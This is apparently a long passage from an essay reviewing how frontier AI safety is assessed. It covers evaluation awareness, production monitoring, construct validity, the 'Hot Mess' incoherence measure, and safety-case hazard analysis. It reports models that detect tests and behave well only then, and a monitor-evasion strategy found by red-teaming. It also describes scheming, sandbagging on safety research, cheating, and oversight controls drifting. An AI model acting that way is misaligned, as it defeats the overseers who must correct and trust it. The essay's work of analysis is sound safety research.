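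This is a practical problem because of how developers train models. When a test reveals a fault, the developer often trains the model on similar scenarios to correct it, which also makes the model more familiar with them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* calls this a feedback loop and gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that one set of honeypots it used to test the model closely resembled scenarios from its training. Over the later stages of training, the share of those honeypots in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

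As with the concealed objectives that Seth and Sankarapu describe, the regress fully undermines testing only if the model recognises tests nearly perfectly. If it sometimes fails to recognise them, more tests help, provided that it does not recognise them all by the same sign.

**More realistic tests** are the natural remedy under the measurement position. Anthropic has begun to connect test models to real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of its own code. OpenAI replays real conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* shows how well these replays can forecast a model's behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted how often various kinds of bad behaviour would occur in use, then compared the predictions with what happened. Among the kinds whose frequency changed by more than half, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly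 in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Models also suspected they were being tested about as rarely in the replays as in real traffic.

This is impressive and shows that much of the problem is practical, but it does not end the regress. Researchers judge a simulation's realism partly by how often models say it is artificial, so a model that suspected a test without saying so would make a poor simulation look realistic. Simulations also have to keep improving because, as OpenAI warns, the next generation of models may easily identify an environment that seems real to the current one. The forecasts were right about behaviour that was common enough in real traffic to count, but a hidden goal might not produce any such behaviour for a long time.

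**Comparison with production** does escape the regress. When a developer monitors a model during real use, there is no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic relies on this more than on anything else. It monitored Mythos Preview while its own staff used it, before customers did, and describes the resulting data as inherently immune to evaluation awareness. Hsu and Arnesen also used this kind of comparison to discover that their test was misleading, which further testing could not have revealed.

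A model at work can still mistake the situation for a test, as models did in up to 23.5 per cent of the attempts that Hsu and Arnesen examined. This is far rarer in general traffic. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of its staff's Codex conversations and about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT replies it sampled. These rates cover only what the models wrote down. A model can also behave well at work because it believes that someone is monitoring it. OpenAI points out that such a model would behave well only where it believes this, so a record of good behaviour under monitoring would not carry over to unmonitored use.

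The comparison therefore assumes that the monitoring notices misbehaviour when it happens, and that the work observed so far includes the kinds of situation in which a hidden fault would show. Both assumptions can be tested by measurement, which is an improvement on the regress. Anthropic tested its monitor on invented transcripts of dangerous behaviour, and the current version flagged all of them. It also let a METR staff member attack the monitor for three weeks, and the best resulting strategy got past it almost every time. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to find such a strategy without being told about it, so the evidence from production again depends on a claim about what the model cannot do.

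The other part is harder to satisfy. Ordinary work contains few situations in which a model could do great harm without being caught, and Anthropic accepts that its staff's use is less varied and less hostile than its tests. For those rare situations it relies on audits, where the model may recognise that it is being tested. Production evidence also arrives only after deployment, and a developer would want to know beforehand about a fault that would do irreversible damage the first time it appeared.

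**Examining the model's internals** can help cover those rare cases, because researchers can look for signs that the model recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity in Mythos Preview that were associated with awareness of being tested, suppressed them, and reran their behavioural tests. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, its behaviour should have worsened. It became modestly worse in some respects, particularly in going along with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited.

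If the researchers had found the right patterns and suppressed them fully, the experiment would end the regress, because a model that cannot represent being tested cannot adjust its behaviour to a test, even one it would otherwise recognise. The new assumption is that the patterns are the right ones and that the model has no other way to tell it is being tested. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. It also did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

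To get that evidence, researchers would have to train a model to misbehave only in situations it takes to be real, suppress the patterns, and see whether the misbehaviour appears in tests. The problem with model organisms applies here too, because the method might work on a planted fault and fail on a natural one. This problem differs from the regress because each such experiment adds some knowledge about when the method works, while another test that the model can recognise adds almost none.

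OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026 to assess its models from inside the company, and their work will cover parts of this problem (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire will examine the models' internals. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. If the last claim is false, finding no subversion in tests or internal use means much less. Apollo has said that it will publish what it could not assess along with what it found.

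## Is it clear what is being measured?

One claim Apollo will assess inside OpenAI is that the models have not tried to subvert oversight in internal use. Before Apollo can count attempts, it has to decide what an attempt is. GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research counts if subversion means anything a model does that weakens such research, but it may not count if subversion requires intent. Two assessors using different definitions could read the same transcripts and reach opposite verdicts, and more transcripts of the same kind would not narrow their disagreement.

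### From a concept to a score

Social scientists often study constructs, which are things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political trust. They connect a construct to data through a measurement model. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, gives the example of the risk that an offender will commit another crime, which researchers estimate from data such as criminal history and drug involvement. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it accurately reflects the construct. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

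Researchers can't check a test's validity by comparing its scores with true values, because they need the test to find those values. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers instead work out what else should be true if the test measures the construct, and then find out whether it is. For example, AI models caught lying should score poorly on a test of honesty, and scores should not depend on whether a model has guessed what the test is for. OpenAI's test of whether agents respect warnings failed a check of the second kind.

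Kasirzadeh treats the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, as a measurement model. The construct is catastrophic risk. The policy defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The data include the AI model's abilities, its scores on tasks related to weapons, and the results of red-teaming. Anthropic used these to assign the model a safety level.

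Kasirzadeh objects that several models could together cause a disaster even if each is below the threshold. The definition also requires that the disaster "wouldn't have occurred without" the model. If an attacker could have used either of two companies' models, neither meets this requirement, because the attacker could have used the other. Under the definition, then, neither model caused a catastrophe. An evaluator could measure each model perfectly and still miss the danger. Kasirzadeh also asks why the threshold should be a particular number of deaths and who has the authority to choose it. These are questions about values, which no evaluation can answer.

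Two reasonable definitions of misalignment can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose a company tests two agents on fifty equally common kinds of office task and records how often each deletes files without permission. Agent A does so in 4 per cent of runs on every kind of task, with no pattern. Agent B does so every time it closes an old account but never during the other forty-nine kinds of task, so its overall rate is 2 per cent. If misalignment means how often an agent does what it should not, A is more misaligned. If it means a settled tendency to do the wrong thing, B is more misaligned, because only B has such a tendency.

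More runs would make both rates more precise but wouldn't show which definition to use, though the planned safeguards might. If the agent must propose each action three times, and software carries out only actions that at least two proposals agree on, A's deletion rate falls to about 0.5 per cent while B's stays at 2 per cent. This makes B the more dangerous agent, although A is more dangerous without the safeguard. A developer can report both numbers but has to specify in the safety case which one supports its claim about harm.

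### Are scattered errors incoherent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure on this difference between erratic and consistent failure. They worked at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, and they wanted to know how very capable models will fail. Such models might steadily pursue goals that nobody intended, or they might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The researchers had each model attempt the same question many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two parts:

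error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 when its answers are scattered but right on average. If an agent deletes files with probability p on some task, its error on that task is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. Agent A has an error-incoherence of 0.96. Agent B has an error-incoherence of 0 because it makes all its mistakes on a task where p is 1.

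Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy hardly differed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. The researchers concluded that advanced AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

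Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a model's squared bias drops from 0.20 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.20 to 0.08, its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Something similar happened with the hardest questions in the Qwen3 experiment, where larger models made fewer errors but bias shrank faster than variance. A reader told only that larger models were "more incoherent" might think they had become more erratic.

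Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but argues that they cannot support the inference from high variance to incoherence, which is a conceptual step. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* likewise accuses the researchers of switching between their technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. Anthropic's blog version makes the two meanings easy to confuse, because its summary calls the variance part of the error "incoherent" and contrasts it with "systematic misalignment".

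Hägele and colleagues report a survey that supports this criticism. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, organisations and other beings by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent something seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. The second group ranked by impression and did not calculate variance as a share of error, yet the researchers present the survey beside their experiments as evidence for the same conclusion.

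The two meanings can also diverge in ways that matter for safety. Suppose a model has the goal of sabotaging its operator's code without getting caught, so it sabotages one run in a hundred, chosen at random. It has a definite goal and a sensible plan, but its error-incoherence is 99 per cent. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has an error-incoherence of zero, but nobody would say its goal is to get chemistry wrong.

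The score also depends on what counts as the same task. If the company had filed all fifty kinds of work under "office tasks", B's deletions would have looked like random errors in 2 per cent of cases, and its error-incoherence would have been 98 per cent instead of zero. Hägele and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they changed the worked examples that came before each science question from one attempt to the next. If a model had reacted systematically to something in those examples, its reaction would have been counted as random variation. A fault with a specific trigger could therefore appear as incoherence whenever testers vary the trigger without knowing it.

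Kinne's alternative is less convincing than her criticism. She describes a third kind of failure, "epistemic drift", in which a model stays consistent with itself while its outputs move steadily away from the truth, and she says the bias-variance method cannot detect it. But if the questions have correct answers, a consistent move away from those answers is bias, which the method does measure. It would miss drift only where nobody has an up-to-date answer to compare with. This is true of much of the work people give to models, so the gap is real but narrower than she suggests. Kinne founded a venture, VeracIQ, around a method for detecting such drift.

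She reports that the researchers advise preventing accidents instead of constraining misaligned goals, which is stronger than what they wrote. They want more attention to accidents, but also to reward hacking (earning a high score in training by unintended means) and to badly specified goals. They say their tasks had clear targets and no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where there is such a mismatch, bias will come to dominate as models improve. Hidden goals are most likely to arise in those settings, so a developer could not use these results to argue that they are improbable.

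Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that consistently optimise one fixed goal make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that change over time. This is true, but systems that write working programs are also a tiny fraction, and training finds those. They would need to show that training is unlikely to find goal-directed systems, but they claim only that finding them would take considerable effort.

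Other critics question whether the evidence supports the conclusion even on the researchers' own terms. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* sets construct validity aside and objects that the results also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that errors scatter more in longer tasks but attributes the single score to at least three separate mechanisms, each with its own remedy. If that is right, a developer could not tell from the score alone what to fix.

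### What can a test of the model alone establish?

Even if researchers agreed on what "dangerous" means, they would still have to say what the word applies to. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

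Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm comes from the web page it links to, which is never shown to the model. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails. They make the same point about biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are also ordinary questions in bioengineering. It also applies to disinformation, since a propagandist can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and reward hacking.

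*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same month, objects that some safety measures do belong in the model and that deciding which ones takes judgement. This is a sensible point, but it contradicts little of the original argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, but they do not say that work on the model is useless.

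Their argument is also weaker now because it depends on the model lacking information about what its output is for, which was a fair description of a chatbot writing an email in 2024. An agent that breaks into a network step by step has information about the network, the stolen passwords and the files it copies. It may still be unable to tell whether the person giving instructions is a criminal or a security specialist with permission, but it has far more information than the chatbot did. And when an agent attacks a system that nobody asked it to attack, the user's purpose is not the problem, so testing the model's behavior makes more sense than it does for phishing.

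A test of a model alone can still prove that the model has an ability. Repeated tests under fixed conditions also show whether a new model is better than an old one at finding software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. In their view, people can misuse any model, so a developer cannot use red-teaming to determine whether misuse is possible.

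The test cannot measure how much harm will follow. In the hypothetical case for M, the chance that an unskilled person breaks into a hospital depends partly on how quickly hospitals repair their software and what else the attacker could use. Narayanan and Kapoor want assessors to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools allow. If another company gave away an equally capable model in the third month, M's marginal risk would fall, even though M and its test results would stay the same.

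This is an argument against calling M safe based on a test score alone, but the score can still be evidence. A safety case already has to name a use and a setting, so the developer can combine a test of M with a survey of hospital networks and an inventory of rival models, all of which someone could measure.

### Long's objection

Safety engineers deal with context by describing it before they begin. Long (2026) explains this process in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, drawing on his time as a PhD student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York. Engineers first draw a system boundary between the system and its environment. The designer usually controls what is inside. If the boundary is too small, nobody takes responsibility for some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks they cannot control.

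Engineers then describe the operational design domain, the range of conditions under which they claim the system is safe. For a driverless shuttle, it might be a few mapped streets, in daylight, below thirty kilometres an hour. Engineers also need to define harm, and Long notes that definitions vary. They usually consider only harm from intended use and exclude deliberate attacks.

Long argues that applying this procedure to a highly capable AI system immediately raises hard scientific problems, so it is unclear how to use the procedure or whether it works. He adds that researchers in agent foundations study these same problems.

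Agent foundations is research into the basic theory of agents, meaning things that pursue goals. Its questions include what it takes for a physical object to have a goal, how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and whether an agent that rewrites itself will keep its goals. Most of the work is mathematical, and much of it does not concern any existing AI system. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* lists three programmes in this field. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is organised. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Factored Space Models are a way to describe causes at different levels of detail.

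The three steps are harder for an AI agent than for a shuttle, which has a body and cannot add parts to itself. A coding agent can start more copies of itself, write programs that keep running after it stops, and leave notes that change what later copies do. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether "the agent" in the Hugging Face incident was the model's weights, one running copy, or the cluster of copies that communicated with one another. An engineer who draws the boundary around a single copy will miss hazards that arise only among many copies.

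The operational design domain of a public chat service includes almost anything a user might type. A developer can narrow it, for example by offering a model only to vetted security specialists. But unlike the shuttle, which can't affect when daylight ends, a capable agent may change its own operating conditions by obtaining a password or persuading someone to give it access.

Harm can be hard to define, a problem that goes beyond Kasirzadeh's complaint about thresholds. Death and damage are easy to recognise, though not always easy to attribute. But if an AI adviser gradually changes what its users want, and they are content with the result, whether they have been harmed depends on whether one judges by their old wishes or their new ones. Philosophers have not settled which to use. The usual restriction to intended use does not help, because safety cases for frontier models are largely about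 attackers, and a model with a hidden goal would act as an adversary even during intended use.

For present models, most of this can be done with careful engineering and without a theory of agents. A company can draw the boundary around everything that runs on its own computers, list what each agent may do, and treat any crossing as a hazard, without deciding which of the things inside is "the agent". Long's comparison is weakest here. A safety engineer's boundary marks where the designer's control and responsibility end. Theorists of agency are looking for the boundary between an agent and the world, which can be in a different place.

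*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives some evidence that this works. The researchers applied three methods from systems safety to an AI coding agent that a frontier laboratory uses internally, and found dangerous scenarios that current safety frameworks do not cover. They took each method as far as public information allowed, and say that going further would require companies to disclose operational data. If Long's objection applied fully to today's systems, the analysis would probably have failed much earlier, for lack of a workable description of the agent. The study was not a complete risk assessment, though, and finding some hazards does not show that the methods would find them all.

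Long's conclusion becomes more plausible as models become more capable. The company's boundary is useful only while something enforces it. If a model could reliably get past any restriction its developer knows how to build, the claim that it will stay within its operational design domain would be a prediction about what it will choose to do, including in situations it has created. Testers cannot sample those situations in advance because they depend on the model's future actions. The developer would need to explain how the model's goals lead to its behaviour, and nobody can. Agent foundations might provide that explanation, but the field has not yet produced results that an engineer could use in a safety case, and the depth of a problem does not show that a particular research programme will solve it.

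No sharp line separates the two situations. Agents already find ways around some restrictions, and developers respond by building better ones. As long as developers can test whether the better restrictions hold, the doubt is mainly about measurement.

### Thermometers before temperature

People who hold the measurement position can answer that scientists rarely wait for a finished concept before they start measuring. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how this happened with temperature. Early makers of thermometers assumed that a liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. They could not check this without knowing the true temperature at each point, which required a thermometer they already trusted. They also had no theory to rely on, because William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose an absolute definition of temperature until 1848, more than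 two centuries after people began using thermometers.

They got around this circularity in small steps. They started with touch, which is crude but can tell hot from cold, so they could reject an instrument that ranked ice above boiling water. They then looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Some early proposals, such as the melting of butter or the heat of human blood, varied too much. Even the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water, so in the 1770s a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water instead.

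Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points of freezing and boiling could disagree widely in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one might read 44 and a water one 26. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming any theory of heat, by requiring that instruments of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. Thomson and others later used measurements of this quality to connect the theoretical definition of temperature to real instruments.

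AI evaluation has some of the same advantages, particularly for abilities. Anyone with access to a model's weights can rerun it on the same input as often as they like. Testers can use human performance as a source of rough fixed points, for example by recording how long a programmer needs for a task. People can also see for themselves that a program works or that a lock has opened, which is the equivalent of touch. If an ability test ranked a model that writes working exploits below one that can't, the test would be obviously wrong, whatever theory of ability its designers held.

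Agreement between instruments is less consistent. Hägele and colleagues calculated error-incoherence in three ways and got similar results, which suggests the arithmetic is sound. But all three methods split error into bias and variance, so their agreement cannot show that this split captures incoherence. METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways, and the results disagreed so badly that Regnault would probably have rejected the measure.

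People could check thermometers against fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and against their sense of touch. For hidden goals, both checks are mostly missing. The best candidates for fixed points are model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults, but the chance of finding a fault depends on how the researchers planted it, much as the boiling point depended on the vessel. The Royal Society committee could standardise the vessel. Evaluators could likewise agree on a standard set of faulty models, which would make their audits comparable, but the audits might still miss natural faults. Evaluators also have no equivalent of touch, because nobody can tell that a model has a hidden goal just by looking at it.

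Studying water also doesn't change it, whereas developers train models on scenarios like those in their tests, so a fixed point for measuring models can move because people used it. Thermometer makers had two hundred years to work on their instruments, and in that time a bad one usually did no worse than spoil an experiment. AI developers replace their models every few months and rely on the instruments they have now to decide whether to release them.

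Thermometer makers were also lucky that different good thermometers were all measuring one quantity, so their readings converged. "Misalignment" and "coherence" may each cover several quantities, in which case instruments will disagree more as they improve, and researchers will have to divide the concept. This may already be happening to "coherence". *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* observes that the word means several things, of which Hägele and colleagues studied only one. It also reports that someone on the research side later suggested a narrower label, along the lines of "cross-sample error-consistency". That label fits what the experiments measured.

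Researchers could use existing methods to train one group of models to pursue a known goal on every run, a second to pursue it only occasionally, and a third to make erratic mistakes with no goal. If error-incoherence did not distinguish the second group from the third, it would be no use as evidence against hidden goals, however many samples were taken. Researchers would then need a measure that did, perhaps one that tracks what a model's mistakes achieve over many runs instead of how much they vary.

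## Should the evidence come from how the model was built?

A measure that reliably distinguished hidden goals from random errors would still test a model only after it was built. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, argue in their March 2026 critique that this is too late to start assuring safety.

The aircraft manufacturers they cite as an example to follow test engines, for instance to see what a bird strike does to a propeller, but the test is one step among many. By then the engineers have chosen materials and shapes with bird strikes in mind and can explain why they expect the part to survive, so a pass confirms their prediction.

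Bayes' rule shows how much careful design adds to a later assessment. Suppose the assessment finds half of all serious faults and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of sound models. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault beforehand, that chance is 2.8 per cent after it passes. If careful design had already lowered the chance to 0.5 per cent, it would be 0.3 per cent after a pass. The York researchers don't put it this way, but their complaint is roughly that frontier developers work on the test and do too little to reduce the chance of a fault beforehand.

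The criticism applies to some of its targets more than others. Clymer and colleagues, who sorted safety arguments into four types, wrote about a "deployment window" and said only that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute proposed a separate safety case for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Feakins and colleagues object that this divides a single process in which a choice at one stage can create a hazard at another. Buhl and colleagues, however, wanted developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted design, training and fine-tuning as development.

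The researchers who brought safety cases to AI justified them by their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this record is no reason to trust the AI version if it leaves out the methods those industries rely on.

### Hazard analysis step by step

The York proposal centres on hazard analysis and takes its definitions from an international guide to writing safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. On the Nimrod, a hot duct in a bay where fuel could collect was a hazard, and a leak that reached the duct was a hazardous event.

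Engineers begin by describing the system and its surroundings and listing the hazards, which is much easier with a written specification. In a hazard and operability study, for example, they go through a chemical plant part by part and ask what would happen if a flow were too high, too low or reversed. They can do this because someone wrote down what each flow should be. Mylius (2025) observed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that frontier AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.

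The next step is to estimate how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. For a pump, engineers can consult failure records and count the people who work nearby. Cybersecurity analysts can do something similar because they have catalogued the steps of an attack and gathered decades of data on attackers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that every part of this calculation fails for loss of control over AI. There is no established way to divide the path to disaster into steps, no catastrophic case has happened yet, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply the numbers.

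Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, its severity would appear to be infinite. They turn to a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the severity is infinite, any cut in the probability is worth an infinite amount, so no effort is disproportionate. To apply the principle, someone has to put a finite value on the loss. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Halving that chance would prevent 4,000 of them, a benefit the developer can compare with the cost. Many people would reject that count because it leaves out future generations, and hazard analysis doesn't provide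 an alternative.

Engineers then reduce the risk. They first try to remove the hazard, and if they can't, they make harm less likely or less severe. A nuclear plant that needs a dangerous chemical gives protective equipment to the staff who handle it. A model developer might change the training data or limit who can use the model. In established industries, a standard often sets how far the risk must be reduced, as ISO 26262 does for cars. The nearest equivalents in AI are safety levels that companies set for themselves.

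Whatever remains is residual risk. Engineers record it in a hazard log along with what they did about it, and a named risk owner either accepts it or pays for more work. Filling in the log honestly is harder than just filling it in, as the "tolerable" fire hazard on the Nimrod showed.

When an ability emerges from training, identifying its hazards is the hardest step. Analysts have no specified behaviour to vary, so they have to imagine hazards or draw on what earlier models did. That is enough for familiar dangers, such as a model helping to make a nerve agent, where the difficulty is in estimating the risk. But before anyone had seen it, few analysts would have listed GPT-6 Astra's habit of doing worse work on safety research. Analysts can't estimate or reduce a hazard they haven't identified, and they can't tell from the hazard log that it is missing.

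### Two hazards from the York case study

Feakins and colleagues tried the method on two hazardous events. In the first, a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves a different goal that it will pursue when it can.

They trace the CBRN ability to the pre-training data, which includes the relevant science. The data are too vast for a developer to remove all of it, so they try to reduce the risk instead of eliminating it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, can teach it to refuse harmful requests. Because some still get through, they add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. RLHF can also make a model sycophantic, and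 the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

The example is deliberately basic and doesn't estimate how much each measure helps. It is useful because of the order in which it considers the measures. A developer who wrote it out would have to explain why filtering more of the data was impracticable before relying on refusals. Testing refusals on the finished model doesn't require that explanation.

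On deceptive alignment, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming (covertly pursuing a different goal) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues read this as an implicit argument from risk reduction. But the figures come from tests, and some of the alignment training Apollo tried at least doubled models' awareness of being tested.

Greater awareness could explain all of the improvement only under rather extreme conditions. Suppose a model schemes only when it fails to recognise a test, and the training only doubled its recognition rate. If that rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent, measured scheming would fall from 10 per cent to 7.5. For scheming to fall to 1 per cent, the model would have to recognise about 47 per cent of the tests before the training and 95 per cent after it. The training therefore probably did reduce scheming, unless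 models recognise far more tests than they mention in their reasoning. A developer cannot rule that out from the training method alone and has to examine the trained model.

The full York argument is a diagram whose top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that, each hazardous event has a branch of argument about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence at the bottom. The evidence comes from various groups' published research, so the diagram shows what a case might look like and does not describe any one model. A developer who cited a published study of data filtering would still have to explain why its result holds for a different model, the sort of explanation Feakins and colleagues found missing beneath C2.2.

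### Do developers know enough about what they build?

A developer could reply that aircraft makers understand their products well enough to make such an argument and AI companies do not. An engineer knows why a thicker blade survives a bird strike and can calculate how much the extra thickness helps before making the blade. A developer can know everything it did in training and still be unable to work out from that what the model will do.

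Suppose a developer filters out 99 per cent of the 20,000 training documents that discuss a certain toxin. An engineer who drains 99 per cent of the fuel from a tank can calculate how much heat the rest would release, but nobody can calculate how much the model will know about the toxin from the remaining 200 documents. Those documents may be enough to teach it, or the model may fill the gaps from ordinary chemistry. The developer has to train the model and test it to find out, so the evidence from development is another test result.

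Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier models. They are especially doubtful about mathematical proof, because engineers have long doubted that it is practical even for simpler software. They think other techniques will carry over.

The reply is right about prediction, but training records have other uses. They can rule out particular causes of a good result. If the programs that scored a model never received its written reasoning, training cannot have directly rewarded reasoning that merely looked good. Anthropic could not say this of Mythos Preview, and testing the finished model would have been a poor way to find out whether the programs had received its reasoning. Records can also show whether a test resembles the training tasks, which affects how much to trust a high score.

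Evidence from how a model was built sometimes reveals a fault directly. Anthropic's checks of training data caught a planted coding fault that its audit of the finished model missed, though that is only one case.

The reply is weakest when applied to the monitoring, access rules and chain of approvals around the model, because people designed these and can analyse them as they would any other organisation.

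### Harm without a broken part

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is an analysis of this kind, by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI and two independent colleagues. They modelled a generic frontier company whose own staff use a coding agent, and reconstructed its safeguards from what real companies have published. They studied the danger that people would lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

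The researchers used three established methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing responsibilities and feedback. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how an instruction, such as an order to shut down, could be unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident.

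STECA produced about 50 items, and the most telling concern who is in charge. The public record named no one responsible for four duties: keeping access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. California's SB 53 requires the assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to check who produces them. The published plans described access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated checks and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), but not who writes the rules that each of these enforces. They also named someone who can temporarily extend a model's use before an audit, but no one with the matching power to reduce it. Companies may have such people without disclosing it, and the researchers claim only that none are named in the public record.

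STPA showed how a correct shutdown order could come too late. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but reviews arrived about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. An alert may arrive after the agent's code is already in a company's codebase.

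FRAM yielded four patterns in which harm builds up even though every part does its job. In the first, several controls loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures. If four independent controls each miss 10 per cent of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each drifts to missing 20 per cent, sixteen in 10,000 do, although no single control looks much worse.

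The second pattern appears overnight, when the company installs a new model and the monitor is still calibrated to the old one. The third takes months, as agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation that become the standard for judging new work. An agent's consistent blind spot then ends up in the tests meant to catch it. In the fourth, a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently, which can happen even when the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time.

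These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has yet observed them in a real company. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, and the researchers had only descriptions of how work is supposed to be done. It also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it cannot cover an agent that adapts to avoid detection. The researchers discarded two candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They declined to rank the rest without internal data.

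A company could collect those data itself. The researchers suggest recording the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. These data describe the organisation, so tests of the model would never include them.

### Does the person who signs understand the argument?

Even when a risk has an owner, that person can accept it without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is becoming more common. People who wrote a good safety case by hand had to understand it, so the document was evidence of their understanding. It is weaker evidence when companies hurry or when AI systems write documents that merely read well.

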